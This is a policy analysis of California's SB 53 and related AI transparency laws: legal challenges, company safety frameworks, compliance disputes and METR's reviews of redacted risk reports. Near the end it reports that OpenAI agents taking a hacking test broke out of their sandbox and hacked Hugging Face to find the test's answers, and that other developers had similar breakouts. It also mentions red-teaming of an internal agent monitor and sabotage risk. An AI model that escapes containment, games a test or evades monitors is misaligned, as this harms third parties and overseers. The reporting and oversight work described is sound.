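Other critics think SB 53 requires too much of companies. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. They all opposed a stricter version than the one that became law, though the state Senate had already passed the bill by 37 votes to none.

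OpenAI opposed SB 53 too, but in 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Elon Musk's xAI is suing over a different California disclosure law, and the Trump administration opposes state AI laws more generally. Opponents of laws like SB 53 make four objections: the laws reveal know-how to rivals, help attackers and foreign states, force companies to speak, and subject a national industry to conflicting state rules.

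Some policy analysts think the focus on frontier developers is a mistake. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters just as much, and that developers cannot do the job alone. This is a fair point about hospitals and banks, which know their own patients and customers far better than OpenAI does, but their regulators will not see a model that a developer uses only internally.

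### Know-how, rivals and property rights

A company may spend years learning which data makes a model better, and a rival that reads about it can skip the failed experiments. xAI made this argument in its lawsuit, calling its training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On appeal it added that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

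SB 53 and the RAISE Act require much less of this kind of information. Neither makes a company describe its training data or methods, and both allow it to redact trade secrets. A rival who reads a safety framework mostly learns how the company tests for danger and what it does about the results. The leading developers were already publishing this information. The EU's Model Report contains far more that a rival would want, but only the AI Office reads it.

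The objection also has a constitutional form. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can count as property. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency show much of this data to the public and, after a time, use it to judge rivals' applications. Monsanto argued that the government took its property by doing so.

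The Court agreed that a company loses its property in a secret once others can read or use it. But whether the government had "taken" the data depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, and that varied because the law had changed twice.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law provided at the time | Would disclosing a trade secret be a taking? |
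| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | An express guarantee for data that qualified as trade secrets | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | Notice that the agency could disclose most safety data | No |

The Court refused to block the law even for the middle period, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. The trial judge had thought the public needed no access to the data, since the agency's approval was assurance enough. The Supreme Court replied that Congress, not the courts, should decide how much disclosure the public needs.

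A company that began training a model after Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 is in roughly the same position as Monsanto after 1978, because it knew the rules in advance. The redaction clause further weakens its takings claim, because the state has not taken a trade secret that the company may remove before publishing. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls the clause a "safety valve" for this reason. A real dispute would arise only if the Attorney General challenged a redaction and the company insisted that the redacted passage was its property.

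The company would have some good arguments in that dispute. Monsanto received permission to sell pesticides in exchange for its data, and the Court relied heavily on that exchange. SB 53 offers no such benefit, since developers never needed California's permission to release a model. The Court also stressed that the government had regulated pesticides for decades, whereas frontier AI has no such history. A company forced to publish a genuine secret might therefore have a stronger case than Monsanto did, but the redaction clause makes that situation unlikely.

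*Monsanto* also complicates later efforts to increase openness. California keeps companies' summaries of internal risks confidential. If legislators later decided to publish the old summaries, companies could argue that they had relied on a promise of confidentiality, as Monsanto had relied on one between 1972 and 1978. Legislators could open future summaries with much less legal risk, but the longer the present rule lasts, the more material may stay closed permanently.

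### Attackers and foreign states

American debates about AI secrets often turn to China. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Frazier cites a 2025 congressional hearing titled "Protecting Our Edge: Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race". Publishing a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief, and publishing a test result showing that a new model is unusually good at cyberattacks would help a foreign intelligence service choose which weights to steal.

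The redaction clauses in the state laws handle obvious cases better than details that are harmless alone but useful to an attacker together. Suppose a framework mentions that an outside firm monitors the company's servers, a job advertisement names the firm's software, and a system card reveals that staff in two cities can reach the weights. A lawyer who checks one document at a time would see no reason to redact any of this, though a cautious company can still avoid the problem by writing less.

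Confidential reporting creates a different danger by putting several companies' secrets in one place. A spy who got into the EU AI Office's files might find the security measures and six-month development plans of most leading developers. California's Office of Emergency Services holds only summaries and brief incident reports, so a thief would gain less there. The EU's stronger checks on companies therefore require better security at the AI Office.

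Too little reporting can help attackers as well. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have made companies report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, whereas the final Act requires a report only if someone is hurt. If hackers used the same weakness against two companies, a report from the first could let officials warn the second. The security objection is a good argument for redaction and careful storage, but not for withholding reports from officials.

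### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies have this protection too. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three tests that courts apply to disclosure laws, and the choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
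| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | The law dictates what someone says outside commerce | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it; few laws pass |
| Intermediate scrutiny, or *Central Hudson* | The law regulates commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | The law requires a commercial disclosure that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, and no undue burden; most laws pass |

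The *Zauderer* test takes its name from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Courts have since used it to uphold much broader duties, such as country-of-origin labels on meat. Some judges and companies want to limit it to its original purpose, correcting misleading advertising. That is still a minority view, but if it prevailed, many ordinary product labels would be harder to defend.

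California lost an important case on this question in 2024. A state law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, disinformation and extremism, and what they did about such posts. X Corp., Musk's social media company, sued. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had.

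The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision. Judge Milan Smith (2024) wrote in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that the reports were not commercial speech, because they made companies reveal their opinions on controversial political subjects. When California called the law a mere transparency measure, Smith asked, "transparency into what?" The reporting requirement probably failed strict scrutiny, since the state could have informed users in less intrusive ways. The court did not decide whether California could still require companies to disclose their terms of service and explain how they enforce them.

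Another Ninth Circuit ruling, from August 2024, concerned a law that more closely resembles SB 53. It required online companies to assess and mitigate the risk that their products would expose children to harmful content. According to an AEI commentary, the court objected that this "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State." SB 53 also requires companies to write about risks and how they reduce them.

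A company that assesses catastrophic risk, however, has to judge whether its own product could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid, rather than judging other people's speech, as it would when assessing "harmful content." Most of what SB 53 requires companies to publish also concerns products they sell.

Opponents could still argue that catastrophic risk from AI is controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold recount that in 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from mobile phones, despite disagreement about the danger. But courts have rejected compulsory cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. California could reply that SB 53 lets each company reach its own conclusions. That may not be enough, since AB 587 let companies have no policy on hate speech, and Smith gave that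 little weight.

If a court struck down part of SB 53, it would probably uphold the requirement to publish basic facts in a transparency report, such as a model's release date and the languages it supports. It would be more likely to strike down the requirement to publish summaries of risk assessments, which are much more useful to the public.

### xAI's suit over training data

The first major test of these arguments in AI is xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013. That law requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of its training data. The summary covers 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, how large they are, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation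 and was too vague to follow.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training disclosure law while xAI's case against it continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. Bernal found that the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models. Someone who wants medical answers may care whether a model has learned from medical data. He rejected xAI's claim that California was trying to influence what its models say, because the law did not tell developers which data to use.

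Bernal then chose the intermediate test. He was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. On the evidence so far, xAI had not shown that it would probably win, though it had "a distinct possibility" of doing so. Later evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that California demands more than it needs.

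The vagueness argument also failed at this stage. AB 2013 lists the topics a summary must cover, and Bernal pointed out that xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. The same reasoning should help SB 53, which lists the ten subjects a framework must cover.

Bernal also criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, Bloomberg Law reported in *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The summaries that companies have already posted also weaken xAI's trade-secret claim in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without suing, and Sokhansanj describes both as general. xAI has posted one too, which names only broad groups of sources, according to Popular AI. If California accepts summaries like these, xAI will struggle to identify a secret the law has forced it to reveal. But AB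 2013 covers models released since January 2022, long before it was enacted, which gives xAI a better argument about its expectations than a company would have under SB 53.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime.

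The appeal concerns only whether to suspend AB 2013 for now, so the judges could rule narrowly. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low" but the possible damage was great. His organisation, which considers SB 53 too weak, joined a brief defending AB 2013, as did the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argues in a separate brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

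Even a win for California might not fully protect SB 53. Bernal upheld AB 2013 largely because it helps customers compare products, but few people choose a chatbot based on whether it could help someone grow a pathogen. His reasoning applies even less to internal models, which customers cannot buy. SB 53's duty to report on these models does the most to reduce secrecy about them, yet it is one of the hardest to justify as consumer information. California would have to defend it on other grounds, such as public safety. The state could point out that the summaries go to officials in confidence, but AB 587's reports also went to the Attorney General, and that did not save them.

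### Conflicting state rules

Free-market policy groups often object that AI companies sell to the whole country and should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. The R Street Institute has urged Congress to deal with a "proliferating patchwork of parochial AI regulations". In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants a single federal law that overrides the states.

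Frontier developers currently face only a small patchwork of state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York rewrote the RAISE Act largely to match California's SB 53, so one carefully written framework should satisfy both states. Their different deadlines for reporting incidents are also manageable, because a company that meets New York's shorter deadline can send California much the same report the same day.

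If the federal government adopts equivalent rules on incident reporting, SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow those instead of the state's. The clause does not cover frameworks or transparency reports, so companies would still have to produce those documents under California law.

The administration's claim that state rules are especially hard on start-ups is weak here, because the heavier duties apply only to large developers, and a start-up that has never trained a frontier model has no duties at all.

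The objection will become stronger if state laws diverge. Illinois will require audits from 2028, New York's office can add new reporting duties, and California may soon set its own safety standards. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that states already disagree about key definitions and which companies to cover. An auditor in Illinois might demand evidence in one form and New York's regulator in another. But such conflicts are an argument for a common national standard, which could require at least as much disclosure as SB 53.

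### The federal attempt to override state laws

President Trump took up the patchwork argument in an executive order of 11 December 2025. The order led the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department on 9 January 2026. Its main job is to challenge state AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026). The memo creating it, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes the President's view that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

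Neither the order nor the task force cancels any state law. Congress can override state law by statute, but a president acting without Congress has to persuade a court that the state law is invalid. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department first identifies a law and refers it to the task force. The Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws was due by 11 March, according to Axios's *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order named only Colorado's law.

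In April the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, which was meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in areas such as hiring and lending. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026), the department argued that the law would itself cause discrimination based on race, sex and religion, violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. That argument would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither deals with discrimination.

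No company or federal agency appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but that does not prove the laws are constitutional. Companies may think compliance costs are too low to justify a lawsuit, or they may be waiting for the Ninth Circuit to decide xAI's case.

In March 2026, the administration released a legislative framework that urged Congress to set one national standard, and a June executive order allowed frontier companies to voluntarily share their models with federal evaluators (Koonin, 2026). The order expressly rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing. Yet that same month, the administration effectively restricted the release of some Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. If a federal law removed the states' disclosure duties without replacing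 them, officials and companies could make such decisions with even less public information.

The main proposals in Congress would not necessarily do that. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Cato Institute summarises as combining federal transparency mandates with an override of some state laws. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), and Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal was under discussion by October. The effect on company secrecy depends more on a law's exact terms than on whether it is state or federal. A federal law that copied SB 53 would extend its duties nationwide but might also prevent California from adding audits.

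By mid-November 2026 Congress had not overridden the state laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londono reports that members of the incoming Congress want heavier regulation, while the President still prefers light regulation and could veto their bills. Unless the two sides compromise, SB 53 will stay in force and the RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027.

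## What companies published in the first year, and what they held back

Anthropic published its framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect. Until then, its main public rules on severe risk were in its Preparedness Framework, an older voluntary document.

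Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep two sets of rules. Anthropic describes its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document for SB 53 and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI has similarly kept its Preparedness Framework alongside its new document.

The split between compliance frameworks and voluntary policies matters because California's Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer breaks the framework it published under SB 53. A company that puts its cautious promises in that framework and its ambitious ones in a voluntary policy may be able to break the ambitious ones without violating the framework. It would still risk a penalty if it falsely claimed to be keeping them. A court might also refuse to treat the two documents as separate, especially where one relies on the other. For instance, OpenAI's new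 framework refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a release.

### What OpenAI's framework commits it to

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of a safety framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. Californians benefit from this overlap because the document also covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, which SB 53 alone would not have required.

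OpenAI describes three tiers of capability in each of three areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. A model reaches the second biological tier if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. One way to reach the top cyber tier is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

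These descriptions show what OpenAI is worried about, but not how it decides that a model has reached a tier. The company compares test results with "pre-determined" performance levels that the document does not give, and then makes a "holistic judgment". OpenAI lists no tiers for manipulation and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". The EU Code calls for measurable tiers, so the full version that the AI Office can read may contain more.

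OpenAI's framework covers models the company has released. It covers models used internally only "in some cases" where the danger is that a model gets around oversight, and it does not specify which cases. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use in general, with evasion of oversight as only one example. If an employee used an unreleased model to plan an attack on a power grid, the Act's wording would cover the risk, but the procedures OpenAI describes apparently would not.

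**Security of model weights.** OpenAI lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person, and detailed logging. It also screens staff and contractors and monitors for unusual activity by insiders. The California Report found in 2025 that outsiders could not tell whether leading developers used insider-threat detection or access controls, so a legally binding written commitment to both is a real gain. But OpenAI's document does not specify which attackers these defences should stop, and a foreign intelligence service is much harder to stop than a criminal gang.

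OpenAI has not marked any redactions. It had little need to, because it refers to sensitive material without including it. Its incident procedures are in an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan, and it reproduces neither. It also omits the test scores that would trigger a higher tier. SB 53 does not require companies to explain omissions of this kind.

The section on outside experts is the vaguest. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts," which doesn't commit it to consulting any.

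Anthropic's framework covers cyberattacks, the same four kinds of weapon, sabotage by AI models, and loss of control. It also uses tiers, and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. The company says much of it reflects "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". Anthropic was already publishing a safety policy and system cards, so the law mainly made its existing practices compulsory.

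### How the other companies compare

The law may have made more difference to companies that had published less. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and EU. Google's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use, and Meta's gives more detail on how the company identifies risks.

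The institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies on evidence sorted under 37 indicators, then averaged the grades. The evidence came from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Collection ended on 3 June 2026, six days after OpenAI published its new framework. The table shows the five companies with fuller frameworks.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks | What the index recommends for the framework |
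| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Numerical thresholds tied to risk; restoring its earlier pledge to pause |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce; no power for leadership to override its Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Measurable thresholds; clarity about who can halt a release; an independent audit |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Measurable thresholds; a way to audit the framework |
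| xAI | F | D | Safeguards and release decisions that follow from crossing a threshold |

xAI's problem is the most basic. A threshold is useful only if something happens when a model crosses it, and the institute found no procedure at xAI connecting the two. The recommendation for OpenAI on internal use is also telling: it should assess the risks before it uses a model widely inside the company "rather than after".

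These grades reflect the opinions of a small panel, not compliance with any law. Even the grade for "information sharing" depends partly on a company's lobbying on AI regulation and whether it endorsed a public statement about superintelligence. Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta's overall grade has risen, OpenAI's and xAI's have fallen, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's have stayed the same. These changes don't show that SB 53 is working poorly, partly because the institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, that are unrelated to disclosure.

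Mistral, the French developer, came last. It has signed the EU Code, but the institute recommended that it publish a full safety framework. Not having published one does not necessarily breach the Code, which requires public summaries only under certain conditions.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness more directly, but its latest edition appeared in December 2025, so it can serve only as a baseline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74% a year earlier. xAI scored 14 out of 100, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* adds that xAI shared no information about its models' risks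 or any steps it took to reduce them.

The next edition should be informative on that last point, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of those things. It will probably be less informative about the law's effect on total scores, because SB 53 does not require a company to disclose a model's size, architecture or training data. A company could therefore comply fully and still score badly.

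### Weaker pledges to pause

Several companies once promised to stop work on a model if it approached a danger threshold, regardless of what their rivals did. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

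Anthropic's case is the most awkward for supporters of SB 53. In December 2025, the company wrote that the law would ensure safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, weakened its commitment to pause. Anthropic made the change openly, and commentators criticized the new text in detail. But the commitment was in a voluntary policy that Anthropic had already separated from its SB 53 framework, so the Act probably did not require the company to publish a justification.

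In return, Anthropic promises more disclosure under the new policy. A commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes Risk Reports every three to six months, which should cover threats, evidence, safeguards and past decisions. Anthropic also undertook to "work towards a practice of" public external review of these reports. The company has therefore replaced part of its promise about how it will act with a promise to disclose more, which is roughly the trade California made when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53.

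An earlier change at Anthropic shows why a duty to explain revisions could help. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned a promise in its first policy, from 2023, about the safeguards known as ASL-4. The web page listing the policy's versions did not highlight the change, though a marked-up PDF linked there discussed it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored companies' frameworks, found other commitments that seemed to have weakened without clear justification. It warned that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless companies provide change logs and reasons.

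In its new framework, OpenAI promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, as SB 53 requires. This will help outsiders follow changes to the compliance document, but not to the Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI keeps the practices that go further than the law.

### Did OpenAI break its own rules?

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the company treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, its first in that category, without definitive evidence that it belonged there.

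*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, designed to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the model required these safeguards, that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before releasing it, and that SB 53 now made the promise binding.

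OpenAI replied that the group had misread the rule and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy in the company's tests, and the company's experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

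Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed the wording before the release.

Outsiders can judge the wording dispute for themselves, and the critics have the stronger case on timing, because a company that explains its rule in the same document that announces the release is in effect judging its own compliance. Whether the model had long-range autonomy is harder to settle. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests. It had cautiously assumed the higher risk when it faced a similar doubt about the model's cyber abilities, but on autonomy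 it assumed the lower risk, which meant it did not have to apply the extra safeguards.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding appears to have become public since. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment in models it uses widely inside the company.

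Both sides of the debate over publication can cite this episode. The Midas Project found an apparent breach within five days of the release, using only published documents. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. But the group could not settle the case from those documents. That would require examining OpenAI's tests and the advice of its internal experts, which only the Attorney General has the power to demand.

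The compliance framework that OpenAI published in May has no equivalent of the disputed rule. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" but does not require safeguards against deception when a model reaches a particular cyber tier. There is no evidence that the February dispute led OpenAI to leave the rule out, but a watchdog would struggle to base the same complaint on this framework today.

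### A reviewer who could read the redacted text

The evaluation organisation METR has been able to check the redactions in some of Anthropic's risk reports, which contain far more detail than SB 53 requires. In the reports, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research or escaping the company's control.

The first review came before SB 53 took effect. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the report both with and without its redactions. METR asked four questions about them:

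- How much had Anthropic removed, and of what kind?
- Did METR agree with the reasons that Anthropic gave in public?
- Did the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's?
- Did any missing passage bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

The redacted passages covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how successive models differ, and the state of its internal research. METR found the redactions justified on balance, but objected that some of the redacted text was important evidence that newer models were not dramatically more capable than older ones. It recommended a public summary. Anthropic then added a note that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power, but did not publish the figure.

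METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had given intellectual property as the reason for four of them and public safety as the reason for the fifth. METR found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It also concluded that the public-safety explanation should have mentioned operational security, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. None of the redactions had much influence on METR's conclusions.

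These faults are small, but one like the first would be significant under SB 53, because the Act has no separate ground for redacting information that is merely commercially sensitive.

The redactions mattered much less than information that had never been in the report. METR asked more than two dozen follow-up questions and learned, for instance, that an automated scan for training environments that rewarded seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the model's environments. It also learned that an experiment on covert sabotage had methodological problems. METR was asked to judge the five redactions, and it did not review whether Anthropic should have included this other information. A reviewer can therefore approve every redaction in a report without judging whether the report tells readers enough.

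The clearest case came in May, when METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had no specific redactions to assess. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate AI research, based mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined," the company wrote.

METR saw the survey questions and a summary of the follow-up. Five employees at first gave answers suggesting a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them, and four changed or clarified their answers, but the fifth never directly answered the question. METR therefore judged the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

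A worse flaw was that the survey's most reassuring answer was only that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same published result as sixteen who put it at 1%. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it thought the report's evidence was inadequate and relied instead on outside evidence, including METR's own tests and months of public use without any credible sign of such automation.

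SB 53 requires a transparency report only to summarize a company's risk assessments. Anthropic's report was much longer than the law requires, but its sentence summarizing the company's survey was wrong, and no reader could have spotted the error.

METR's work depends on the companies' consent. It signed a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic, which could remove sensitive information from the reviews and, during this trial period, veto their publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, but the company did lead METR to reword one minor point in the review of the Opus 4.6 report to reveal less about how training had changed. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

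Other companies have given METR different kinds of access. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour, and had found several new weaknesses. An earlier test of Anthropic's monitoring had a similar result. OpenAI's framework mentions continuous monitoring as one of its protections, but readers could not have learned from that phrase how easily a model might evade it.

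### Disclosures that the law did not require

Some of the most revealing disclosures of the year were voluntary. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 runs to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). In it, the company admitted to a serious lapse, which The Next Web describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of its contractors and used the models without the bioweapon filters.

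Anthropic had another model search the conversations for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tested the model's defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Since the lapse caused no known harm, Anthropic would probably not have had to report it as a critical safety incident, and could easily have left it out of a brief summary of risk assessments.

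The same report covers a model that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, could only guess why, suggesting that it might have been specialised for internal work or too dangerous to sell. He also noted that the report described the situation as of 15 July, and that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review, though it had the authority to do so. METR later reviewed two sections and published its findings in October and November.

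In August, OpenAI announced that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was applying the if-then rule of a safety framework to a model that customers could not yet use, and the public learned about it because OpenAI chose to announce it.

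Outsiders cannot tell how typical these disclosures are. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies shared non-public information about their risks, on condition that any of them could withdraw without the public being told. They could also remove or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing text was highly relevant to its conclusions. Readers therefore do not know whether a fifth company withdrew or what the four removed.

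California's Office of Emergency Services may know more about internal models from the confidential summaries it receives. If another company reached a threshold like Astra's this year without disclosing it publicly, that may appear in one of those summaries.

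## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 as a test of the laws

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had got into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that AI agents had carried out from start to finish, reaching some internal datasets and credentials. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement and promised to contact any affected customers, but it did not know whose model the agents used.

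OpenAI did not know who the attackers were either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. Three days later, after an alert about a different matter, its staff found evidence that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, according to OpenAI's August technical report. They told Hugging Face that day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed that the agents had been taking an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards turned off, and had broken into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers, also took part.

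That week, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that other developers' silence did not prove they had nothing to report. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local reports that in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

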